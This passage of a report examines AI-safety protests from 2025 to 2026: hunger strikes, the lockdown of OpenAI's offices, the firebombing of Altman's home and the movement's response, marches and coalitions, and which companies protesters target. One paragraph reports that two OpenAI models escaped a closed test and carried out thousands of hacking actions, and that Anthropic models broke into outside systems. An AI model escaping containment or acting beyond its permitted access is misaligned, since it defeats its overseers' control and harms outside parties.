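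The British government could change its prison rules by itself, but Anthropic can't stop OpenAI or Google from building superintelligence. It can, however, slow its own work without shutting down. On November 30, 2026, a week into Callender's fast, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*). The delay met none of Callender's conditions, and nothing published connects it to his fast.

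Google DeepMind could also have promised the conditional pause that Trazzi asked for. Skeptics within the AI safety movement object that the promise would change nothing, because the condition would never be met without government action. But having Hassabis on record as willing to stop could still be useful, particularly if politicians later claimed that the industry would never accept a pause.

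The best argument for a hunger strike over AI is that it can show sincere belief in the warnings, which many people doubt anyone holds. When a chief executive says that AI could kill everyone and then raises billions of dollars to build it, people may reasonably suspect marketing. Someone who fasts for a month has no product to sell, or at least suffers a great deal for the publicity.

Skeptics doubt the forecast as well as the strikers' sincerity, and a sincere person can be badly mistaken. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was better evidence about the forecast, because he gave up a job at the company and knew its work from the inside. A fast may have more effect on employees who already share the concern. Trazzi said people at DeepMind supported his, but it is easier for employees to sympathize than to refuse to work.

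### A halt or a warning label

Callender would have accepted either a warning on Anthropic's products or a complete halt to its AI development combined with lobbying for a treaty. These demands put the company in very different positions. If Anthropic refuses to halt, it can say that halting would destroy its business while its competitors carried on. Plenty of people who dislike the company would find that reasonable, so refusing brings it little shame.

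Refusing the warning would be more awkward, because Anthropic would have to explain why its customers shouldn't hear what it has already told investors. It could reply that putting "AI might kill everyone" on the product would be misleading, since nobody thinks the product will kill its users today. It might offer milder wording, which would give the two sides something to negotiate.

The suffragettes and the Irish prisoners also made fairly small demands for much larger causes. Wallace Dunlop fasted over her status in prison, not for the vote, and Sands's five demands did not include British withdrawal from Northern Ireland. Their opponents resisted because of what granting the demands would imply. Treating republican prisoners differently from ordinary criminals would have suggested that their violence was political. Similarly, a warning label would cost almost nothing to print, but Anthropic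 would be telling every customer that its industry might end the world.

A label wouldn't make any model safer, though. Some users might support regulation after reading it, but most would probably soon ignore it, as people do with other everyday warnings. A halt would deal with the danger much more directly, at least at one company. The demand Anthropic is most likely to grant would therefore do little by itself to prevent extinction, and a striker has to decide whether winning it is worth the risk to their health.

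### Moral blackmail

Gandhi fasted many times but objected to the kind of prison hunger strike that suffragettes and Irish republicans held. He thought such strikes were coercive and close to blackmail, whereas he saw his own fasts as appeals to the conscience of fellow Indians. An Australian immigration minister called an asylum seeker's hunger strike "emotional blackmail" and warned that giving in would lead hundreds or thousands of others to try the same.

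Delmas agrees with part of this criticism. She thinks that deliberately starving oneself is a form of violence, even though the striker is the only victim, and that using it to force a concession is coercive. But she doesn't think coercion is always wrong. She argues that prisoners have a right to hunger strike, both to seek a remedy for abuse and to resist oppression, because they depend on their guards for everything and the official ways to complain often fail.

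That argument doesn't extend to Reichstadter or Callender. Delmas says that people who fast in public places need only the ordinary right to protest. Both men could also vote, publish, march and lobby. They had a right to stop eating, but that doesn't mean Anthropic had a duty to do what they asked.

Being willing to starve doesn't make a demand reasonable. In one of Delmas's examples, Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, went on hunger strike in prison to demand a better PlayStation and more adult games. Delmas thinks the prison should record even his complaint and provide medical care, but need not grant his demands. Similarly, a patient who hoped that AI would find a cure could fast to make Anthropic go faster, while someone else fasted for the opposite. The company would need some reason other than hunger to choose between them.

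How coercive a fast is depends on what the striker threatens. Trazzi stopped on medical advice and Reichstadter would have settled for an explanation, so their protests were closer to the appeals that Gandhi defended. A striker who vowed to die unless Anthropic shut down would put far more pressure on the company, but would also be using the threat of their own death to try to settle a question that affects everyone.

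### Self-harm and imitation

Reeves and colleagues, writing in a psychiatric journal, call a hunger strike "potentially lethal". Prolonged starvation wastes muscle, including the heart, and can permanently damage the brain and nerves. Water and vitamins don't remove the danger. Eating again can also be fatal, because it can upset the mineral balance the heart needs. Delmas cites a study of French prisons in which about 91 percent of hunger strikers got no help when they resumed eating, despite the high risk of complications.

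Hunger strikers usually want a concession, not death, which is why doctors distinguish them from people who are suicidal. But observers can find it hard to tell the two apart, especially when the demand is so large that nobody could grant it. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Reichstadter's fast looked more like delusional self-harm than legitimate protest, and worried that attention from the movement would encourage others.

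Others, including Trazzi, followed Reichstadter. From an organizer's point of view, this is how a protest grows. It also means a person who starts a fast bears some responsibility for those who copy it, including anyone younger, in worse health or less willing to stop.

Todd Andrews, who joined a mass hunger strike in a Dublin prison in 1920, later doubted that he and his comrades had really volunteered. He recalled that the pressure to show solidarity was "so powerful as to amount to an order" (Century Ireland). AI protesters are not locked up together, and several have set limits or stopped when doctors told them to. But someone who expects everyone to die within a few years may not care much about lasting damage to their health, and friends who share that belief may find it hard to talk them out of a fast.

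## Threats, violence and the movement's response

In November 2025, members of Stop AI began to fear that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the group, might hurt someone. It is still unclear whether he threatened to. Five months later, prosecutors charged a man with trying to kill Sam Altman. The man had posted on the forums of two AI protest groups. After each case, critics asked whether people who warn of extinction from AI share the blame.

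### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

Most of what is known about the quarrel comes from Matthew Hall, whom Stop AI had elected leader on October 28. On Sunday, November 16, Kirchner argued with other members about the wording of messages for a demonstration and walked out of the meeting. Hall said that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. The next day Kirchner was apologetic, but by Hall's account he also said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members called the police, without result.

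Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, November 21, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He was due in court that day over the OpenAI blockades but did not appear. Members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. He had taken his bicycle and left his phone and laptop behind.

Shortly before 11 a.m., San Francisco police received an emergency call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices, WIRED reported. On a police radio recording, a speaker named the man and said he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. A senior member of its security team later wrote to them that there was "no indication of active threat activity".

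The calls, the lockdown and Kirchner's absence are well established, but the evidence for the threat is secondhand, and nobody has published a threat in Kirchner's own words. Some of the callers were Kirchner's colleagues, yet Stop AI said publicly that it was "unaware of any specific threat that has been issued". The group had not believed that he had a weapon or could get one. The callers may have reported a fear that others passed on as a threat.

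The warrant for Kirchner's arrest concerned only the missed hearing, KQED reported. No charges are known to have been filed over the alleged threat or assault. At Stop AI's press conference before her trial in 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn turned to the camera streaming the event and asked Kirchner to get in touch, according to Gazetteer SF. There was still no public word of him by December 2026.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

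Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at the headquarters. Nobody was hurt.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists two federal charges: attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The local district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged the man with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

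Federal investigators allege that Moreno-Gama was carrying a document in which he called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and admitted trying to kill Altman. He also wrote of humanity's "impending extinction", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The US attorney said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

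Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). She had earlier called the case a "property crime, at best". Psychosis would not rule out a political motive. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, and no verdict is known.

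Police also considered whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), although such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

#### His contact with protest groups

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public chat server on Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), none explicitly called for violence, although moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. The group also said he had held no role, joined no campaign and attended no event. In December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

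He also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he stopped posting after getting a firm yes, several months before the attack. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that he was more explicit with the hosts of an AI podcast, discussing "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive.

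### Other incidents in 2026

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a gunshot at Altman's home, according to Global News' *Attempted murder charge laid in attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026). Nobody was injured, and no connection to protest over AI has emerged. Most of the other known incidents are threats, and several are hard to interpret:

- On April 15 a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest, according to Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*.
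- The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children online. He described it as punishment for a theft.
- Anthropic reported a man to police for telling Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he had been joking. Boguslaw, who recounts the case in an article critical of Anthropic's monitoring of activists, adds that the company refused to show police the messages.
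- South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He was apparently joking after the chatbot's answers annoyed him, according to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

Opponents of data centers may have been responsible for a separate attack. Three days before the firebombing, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city council member in Indianapolis who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "No data centers". Police shared no details about a suspect or motive. Researchers at Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in a year in which people threatened or harassed local officials over AI policy or data centers.

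Ellis and colleagues describe a surge in violent rhetoric and threats, and the police records they use support this account. But the people involved had various grievances, including one over a job application and another over a frustrating chatbot. The firebombing is the only 2026 incident with a known link to fear of human extinction from AI.

### What the groups did

PauseAI disowned Kirchner within days of the lockdown and Moreno-Gama after the firebombing. Its US organization set out its rules in a statement about the lockdown. Volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organizers check the signs at protests and turn away any with images such as blood, or with figures of speech that someone might take for a threat. One volunteer makes sure the crowd doesn't block the sidewalk. PauseAI also counts damage to property as violence.

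These rules cover people who volunteer or come to a protest, and Moreno-Gama apparently did neither. PauseAI banned him from its server after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, the group's usual practice after a ban, but stopped once colleagues realized investigators might need them. In its statement, PauseAI promised to keep moderating its forums and condemning violence, but it announced no new rule or training. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told Duffy that the group would "double down" on lawful advocacy.

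Stop AI had more to do in response, because Kirchner was one of its founders. It refused him the money, expelled him, told the police he might be dangerous and alerted the security teams of the major AI companies. In its public statement, it told him "We care about you" and ended by promising "We WILL win." One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found that ending inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety. Hall wanted Stop AI to rely less on frightening people and more on hope.

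After the firebombing, Stop AI wrote that it had removed both co-founders in 2025 over "provocative statements regarding violence", but it never broke as fully with Guido Reichstadter as with Kirchner. Reichstadter publicly called for "direct nonviolent action" in December 2025, and in 2026 he spoke at the group's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with Stop AI.

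Other organizations that warn about AI also condemned the firebombing. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, also said that preventing radicalization has to be "an active, ongoing effort" because people can mistake arguments about the high stakes of AI for a justification of extreme action. He did not blame the AI safety community.

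### Whether talk of extinction invites violence

Two days after the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". Jenkins criticized "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, told Goldman that apocalyptic claims can radicalize young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* makes the same argument about Kirchner's case and quotes a press release in which he said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved.

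The evidence for this view is mainly what the two men said and wrote. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama mentions extinction. Kirchner's friends recalled that he often talked about AI killing his sister and seemed to be struggling. Both men clearly feared extinction, but that doesn't establish that either would have been peaceful without that fear. If Ward is right about the psychosis, the warnings may have influenced whom Moreno-Gama chose to attack more than whether he attacked anyone. Very few of the many people who have heard the same warnings have been violent.

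The companies' leaders, including Amodei and Altman, have issued such warnings too. Executives have also predicted huge job losses, which Fortune (2026) described as one cause of the backlash against AI. If PauseAI is responsible for the effects of its frightening forecasts, company leaders are also responsible for the effects of theirs.

OpenAI employees disagreed publicly. Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, objected to lumping all critics together as doomers, but took a more favorable view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full.

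Some ways of talking about the danger are probably riskier than others. A forecast that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone doesn't imply any particular action, but calling a company's work murder, or comparing it to a gun at everyone's head, casts the company as an attacker and suggests a right of self-defense. The speaker may add that only nonviolent action is acceptable, but a distressed listener may remember only the accusation. Campaigners therefore have reason to choose their words carefully, since even an accurate warning can have a bad effect on someone who hears it.

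### Whether peaceful protest is an outlet

PauseAI argues in response to its critics that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without organized movements they would act alone, with nobody "urging restraint". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment and, at the margins, extreme behavior. He cited the Luddites, who he said turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

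The argument that protest groups prevent violence by offering a peaceful outlet is hard to test, because nobody can count the attacks they have prevented. The two known cases don't fit it well. Moreno-Gama knew of two groups that offered peaceful ways to act, but there are no reports that he joined either group's protests. Kirchner had spent more than a year organizing nonviolent blockades, and by Hall's account he lost patience because they weren't working. Unsuccessful protests may therefore frustrate the people who most need an outlet.

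Kirchner's case does support PauseAI's point about restraint. He belonged to a small group whose members noticed that he had changed, kept him away from the money and called the police. Moderators on a public forum knew Moreno-Gama only from his messages. Stop AI's ban on discussing violence was reasonable, but once Moreno-Gama went silent, its members could no longer argue with him or notice that he was getting worse.

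### How violence affects support for a movement

Fournes feared that more attacks would make a peaceful movement look dangerous. But Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that opponents of AI were gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticized the fringe. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radicals increase or reduce support for its moderates.

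Research on violence by movements mostly supports Fournes. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or occupying powers. They found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Omar Wasow, who studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s, found that white voters near nonviolent protests moved toward the Democrats, while those near violent ones moved away. Both studies concern collective action, so they are an imperfect guide to an attack by one man whom every major group disowned. The radical tactics studied in experiments resemble the blockades more than the firebombing.

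People still joined PauseAI UK in large numbers that September after the firebombing, though the group might have grown faster without the attack. Some people online had cheered the attack and called Moreno-Gama a hero. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs.

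## Marches, occupations and new coalitions in 2026

PauseAI had predicted that more than 100 people would attend its mock trial outside Google DeepMind in June 2025. Transformer reported that a few dozen came. In November 2026, PauseAI's British branch led about 1,000 people through central London. By then, AI safety groups were protesting alongside climate campaigners, students, illustrators and a nurses' union, most of whom had other complaints about AI.

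### London, February 28

PauseAI UK organized its first large march with Pull the Plug, a group founded in late 2025 by Frieda Lurken, who had helped start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film. The marchers walked from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, briefly stopping traffic on a main road. Afterwards they discussed their worries about AI in small groups. PauseAI (2026) wanted the heads of the leading companies to publicly support a pause as a first step toward binding international rules.

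Estimates of the turnout varied enormously:

- Real Media's *Pull the Plug* put it at about a couple of hundred.
- Transformer gave an estimate of 300 at the peak.
- PauseAI said more than 300.
- Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussions.
- A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) recalled "thousands".

The first four figures are compatible if people came and went during the day, but the last is far too high. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says equal numbers of people came from PauseAI and Pull the Plug. If so, PauseAI brought about 150 people, roughly three times as many as in June, and working with Pull the Plug doubled the crowd.

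The march also drew people who don't follow the AI industry. That week, Anthropic was in a public fight with the Pentagon, and OpenAI replaced it as the supplier of AI for the US military's classified systems. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about this, but asked some protesters and found they hadn't been following it.

### San Francisco, March to September

A few days later, the Pentagon dispute brought protesters to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that they were protesting the company's military contract, whose safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons many critics thought too weak. In September, protesters at OpenAI's developer conference objected to its immigration enforcement and military contracts.

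In a "Stop the AI Race" march on March 21, Michaël Trazzi's group went to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask their chief executives for a conditional pause. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) described dozens of protesters outside Anthropic, while the organizers' event page listed 189. The true number is probably in between, because people often sign up for a free event and stay home, and others may have joined along the route.

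The second march, on July 11, started at OpenAI's headquarters and went on to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026) reported from the march for a local news site in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*. Sloan, who took part, estimated the crowd in the "low hundreds". There are no known arrests from either of Trazzi's marches or from the one in London.

Trazzi's group drew a much smaller crowd on September 17 outside Dreamforce, a business software conference in San Francisco. About two dozen people came, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). The rally took place nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation had put the risk of extinction all over the news. But it was held on a Thursday morning, and Salesforce, which runs Dreamforce, is not a frontier AI company.

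### The occupation in Washington, August 10

For two hours, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of Washington's Gallup Building, which houses OpenAI's lobbying office. The Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT organized the protest. Police arrested 13 people for unlawful entry, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The headline overstates what happened, since the article places the students in the building's lobby, not in OpenAI's office.

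The protesters' banner read "Stop Stealing Our Future", and some carried signs accusing OpenAI of buying their senator. The occupation was part of a campaign in more than 20 states that August to get politicians to "Dump Big Tech". The campaign wanted them to refuse the industry's money, which they could do without having any opinion about superintelligence.

### The October walkout

On October 20 a new campaign group called Irreplaceable held a national walkout to "Freeze AI". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* eventually listed 22 partner organizations, including the Women's March, National Nurses United, Public Citizen and Sunrise. Most work mainly on other issues. The list also included Trazzi's group and David Krueger's nonprofit, Evitable, but not PauseAI.

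No national turnout figure has been published. Dozens of students walked out at SUNY Purchase in New York, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). In San Francisco, people rallied outside OpenAI and called on Congress to regulate AI, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

Irreplaceable compared the walkout to the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park on June 12, 1982. It wrote that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink", which overstates the march's effect. The United States began deploying new nuclear missiles in Western Europe 17 months later, and the two governments did not agree to eliminate such missiles until 1987. The campaign is still a good model for a coalition in that supporters with many reasons for opposing the arms race asked both governments for the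 same thing, a mutually verifiable halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

### Anthropic's stock market debut and two marches in London

More than 100 people, including members of Stop AI, protested outside Anthropic on November 19, mostly calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. By 2:30 p.m. many had gone home, and police had handcuffed at least four people for blocking the lobby doors. A police lieutenant said officers would give the four, including Guido Reichstadter, a ticket and a court date and then release them.

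In New York, police arrested at least four people who rushed to block the front door of Nasdaq's building in Times Square. Stop Funding Billionaires had organized the protest over retirement savings, but one of those arrested also talked to Wilkins about immigration raids, the US military and water for data centers. This protester wanted a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout for technology companies if the market crashed. The San Francisco crowd wanted Anthropic to stop a particular kind of research, while the New York group was mainly concerned with who would lose money if Anthropic failed.

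Two days later, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand a pause on AI. Mills reported about 1,000 people. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, gave nearly the same figure and described most of the marchers as young. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reported "hundreds". Chris, a 33-year-old marcher, told Anadolu that he knew the danger sounded like science fiction but that many experts were warning about it.

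On December 5, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people along the same route behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. They demanded state controls on AI and on the growth of data centers. Police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon.

### How fast the protests grew

*One year of PauseAI UK* estimates that attendance at the group's protests has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, 300 marchers in February would have become about 720 by November 21, almost nine months later:

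300 × 2^(8.8/7) ≈ 720

The reported turnout of 1,000 was well above this. Coxon's resignation probably explains much of the difference. The February crowd also included Pull the Plug's supporters, so PauseAI's own following grew even faster. But a few rough counts aren't enough to establish that the growth is exponential, and growth isn't guaranteed, as the turnout of two dozen at Dreamforce shows.

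PauseAI UK hopes one day to bring a million people to Westminster. Getting there from 1,000 would take about ten more doublings, or nearly six years at the same pace, and many of its members think they have much less time. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who paused her degree to work on AI safety and helped organize an emergency protest after Coxon resigned, believes that AI could cause human extinction within two years, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. In its plan, the group allows for this by assuming that an AI disaster, serious but not fatal to humanity, will suddenly bring out far larger crowds. It would then need organizers and local groups ready.

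### Who joined

The early protesters were mostly volunteers who had read about AI risk and had no connection with the companies. Coxon's presence outside Anthropic's headquarters made it harder to dismiss the crowd as uninformed. Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, spoke at the same rally. Current employees of the companies have not joined these protests in visible numbers.

Other newcomers brought additional concerns. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its app store prices, spoke at the February march about corporate power and barely mentioned AI. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators came because AI companies had used artists' work without permission. One had spent six hours making a flag to denounce AI as "the thief of everything". Mad Youth Organise, which campaigns on young people's mental health,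 also supported the march.

### What the coalitions gained and what they gave up

Fournes of PauseAI told the February crowd that people worried about safety, labor, democracy and art had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down". Lurken said the camp worried about future catastrophe and the camp worried about present harm would have to come together to make an impact. *One year of PauseAI UK* makes a practical case for linking these concerns, calling job losses and autonomous weapons a "good stepping stone" toward thinking about extinction because people find them easier to imagine.

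The difficulty is that the protesters' grievances have different remedies, and different people would have to provide them:

| Grievance | Possible remedy | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | A pause, or a ban on recursive self-improvement | All the major companies together, or governments |
| Military and immigration work | Changing or ending a contract | The company that signed it |
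| Electricity and water use | Limits on data centers | Local or national government |
| Political spending | Refusing the industry's money | Individual politicians |
| Harm to young people's mental health | A tax on technology companies to pay for care | Parliament or Congress |
| Lack of a public say | Binding citizens' assemblies | National government |

Some of these remedies could conflict. After the February march, the coalition asked the British government both to support a global pause and to carry out the decisions of binding citizens' assemblies, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). An assembly, whose members are usually chosen by lot, might hear the evidence and decide against a pause. PauseAI would then have to either accept a decision it thought could be fatal or oppose the process it had marched for.

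A pause on new frontier models would also do little for many of the people who marched for one. Existing models would keep using electricity and competing with illustrators. Sloan supports a pause partly because so much use of AI would continue, and cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who often says that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb the AI they already have. This may not reassure people who have lost work to that AI.

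The overlap between AI safety and data center campaigns is more useful. Companies need large data centers to train frontier models, so a limit on building them could slow the race as well as save water and electricity. The two groups can therefore support the same limit for different reasons. However, a company might respond by building somewhere else.

A long list of complaints also lets the target choose which one to answer. A government could set stricter rules on data centers' water use and say, accurately, that it had listened to the protesters, while companies went on building more capable models. *One year of PauseAI UK* warns that there are often large short-term incentives to "water down" the group's demands. The group is glad that its name commits it to a pause, and it treats the many risks it talks about as reasons for that single policy.

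The London marches suggest that a narrow demand doesn't necessarily draw a smaller crowd. PauseAI's November march was larger than the march two weeks later. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage as reasons to join the later march, but did not mention extinction. It offered separate groups for climate campaigners, trade unionists and students. However, PauseAI may have benefited more from Coxon's warning, which was about its own subject, and some people may have been unwilling to march twice in two weeks. At least one marcher, Sloan, came because the demand was clear.

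In February, though, PauseAI needed the help. A turnout of 150 would still have been a record for the group, but a much less impressive one than 300. A coalition may be most useful when a movement is still small, as long as the coalition's members can agree on which concessions they would accept.

### Compared with protests against data centers

In the same month as the London march, about 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital over data centers, according to Platformer. Turnout was similar to Trazzi's in San Francisco and not far below the estimated peak in London, though a single example can't show which cause draws more people. Opponents of data centers can protest in many more places, because every project has neighbors. On the weekend of the London march, the environmental group Global Action Plan coordinated several demonstrations against data centers around Britain.

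Those neighbors are also trying to influence a smaller decision. A few hundred residents are a large crowd at a council meeting about one building, and the council can often refuse permission or impose conditions. When the same number of people protest outside OpenAI, they are asking for something that depends on its rivals and on governments abroad.

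## Choosing which company to protest against

Anthropic is the AI company best known for its concern with safety, yet two hunger strikes took place outside its headquarters. Wilkins wrote during Reichstadter's 2025 fast that Anthropic might seem an odd choice "at first glance". But the company had just raised about $13 billion, and one of its founders expected AGI as early as 2027 or 2028. Reichstadter complained that a company truly frightened of AGI would not be growing so fast.

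### Where the protests went

The table lists the main protests that AI safety groups and their allies held at each company between May 2023 and early December 2026.

| Company | Rallies and marches | Blockades and occupations | Hunger strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023; February 2024; May 2025; February, March, July, August and October 2026 | September and October 2024; February 2025; August 2026 | None |
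| Anthropic | March, July and November 2026 | November 2026 | September 2025; November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2023; June 2025; February and July 2026 | None | September 2025 |
| Meta | September 2023; February 2026 | None | None |
| Microsoft | May 2023 | None over AI safety | None |
| xAI | March 2026 | None | None |
| Chinese developers | None known | None known | None known |

Protesters have chained doors only at OpenAI and have fasted outside only Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reichstadter did both. Unlike chaining doors, which can obstruct people who won't listen, a fast depends on someone inside the company caring about the striker. Reichstadter also had a practical reason to avoid OpenAI, because he was awaiting trial for blocking its doors. Trazzi thought OpenAI would have removed a hunger striker sooner.

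Distance partly explains which companies protesters choose. PauseAI UK picked Google partly because DeepMind was nearby, and OpenAI and Anthropic are within walking distance of each other in San Francisco. DeepSeek's office is far away in Hangzhou, and people who protest in China risk much harsher punishment than a week in jail.

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, has faced plenty of protest, but little of it over catastrophic risk. *“SpaceXAI Has Gotta Go” Protesters Gather Outside of SpaceXAI Headquarters* (Liu and Lindberg, 2026) reported that people had gathered outside its Palo Alto building every Monday for four months to protest Musk's politics and sexual deepfakes made with xAI's model, Grok. One regular took credit for some hedges that she said the company put up only on protest days. In November, a group of older activists came in cardboard nude costumes,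 according to *Barenaked Grannies Against Grok* (San Francisco Bay Area Raging Grannies, 2026).

### The most reckless company or the most responsive

Stopping the most reckless company would remove the most danger, but protesters first have to agree on which company that is. In August 2026, some of them danced into the lobby of OpenAI's building in Bellevue, Washington, to mock an accident the month before, in which two OpenAI models escaped a closed test and reportedly carried out some 17,600 hacking actions in four days, according to GeekWire's *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Meta and xAI faced less protest than their records warranted, since Meta had published model weights that it could not take back and xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report.

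Hours before he began his own fast, Trazzi made the case for choosing a responsive company. He agreed that Anthropic was more safety-conscious than its rivals, and thought this was a reason to protest there. Many of its employees cared about safety, he reasoned, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments among them. Amodei had warned so publicly about AI that he would look inconsistent if he treated the striker badly. Trazzi also believed that the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047 had come from its employees and from Amazon, an investor.

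He expected Reichstadter to have a better chance of a meeting at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but there is no sign that Amodei met him. Trazzi had more success at DeepMind, where he reportedly talked to two sympathetic employees and to David Silver, one of its best-known researchers, who was vaguely sympathetic. A skeptic replied that some people at DeepMind already thought the risk was very high, and that a hunger strike probably wouldn't change what they did at work.

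Other companies besides Anthropic have such employees. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), a study of political donations, found that OpenAI's workers had sided with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also joined public campaigns to influence AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

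Research on other industries suggests that Anthropic's reputation makes it a likely target. In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) found in data on corporate boycotts that companies that tried to look socially responsible became more vulnerable to activists. They argue that people notice more when such a company falls short, and that activists target reputable companies to get more attention for their causes.

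Past concessions may matter too. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) argues that activists prefer companies that have given in before, because they look like easy wins, and stubborn companies, because they make people angry enough to join a campaign. Companies in between attract the least protest. The paper tests this idea on activists' dealings with 300 large companies over 15 years. The idea could help explain the interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it fits xAI badly, because safety campaigners have mostly ignored xAI even though it shows little sign of listening to them.

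These studies examine which companies activists target, but not which protests succeed. Amer and Bonardi come closer to addressing success. They write that companies tend to address activists' complaints when their reputation is at serious risk, and have less reason to do so otherwise. Anthropic has more of a reputation for safety to lose than xAI does. But a company can also protect its reputation with a gesture, without changing its research.

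### A simple comparison

Suppose protesters want one company to stop training more capable models, whatever its rivals do. They could compare possible targets like this:

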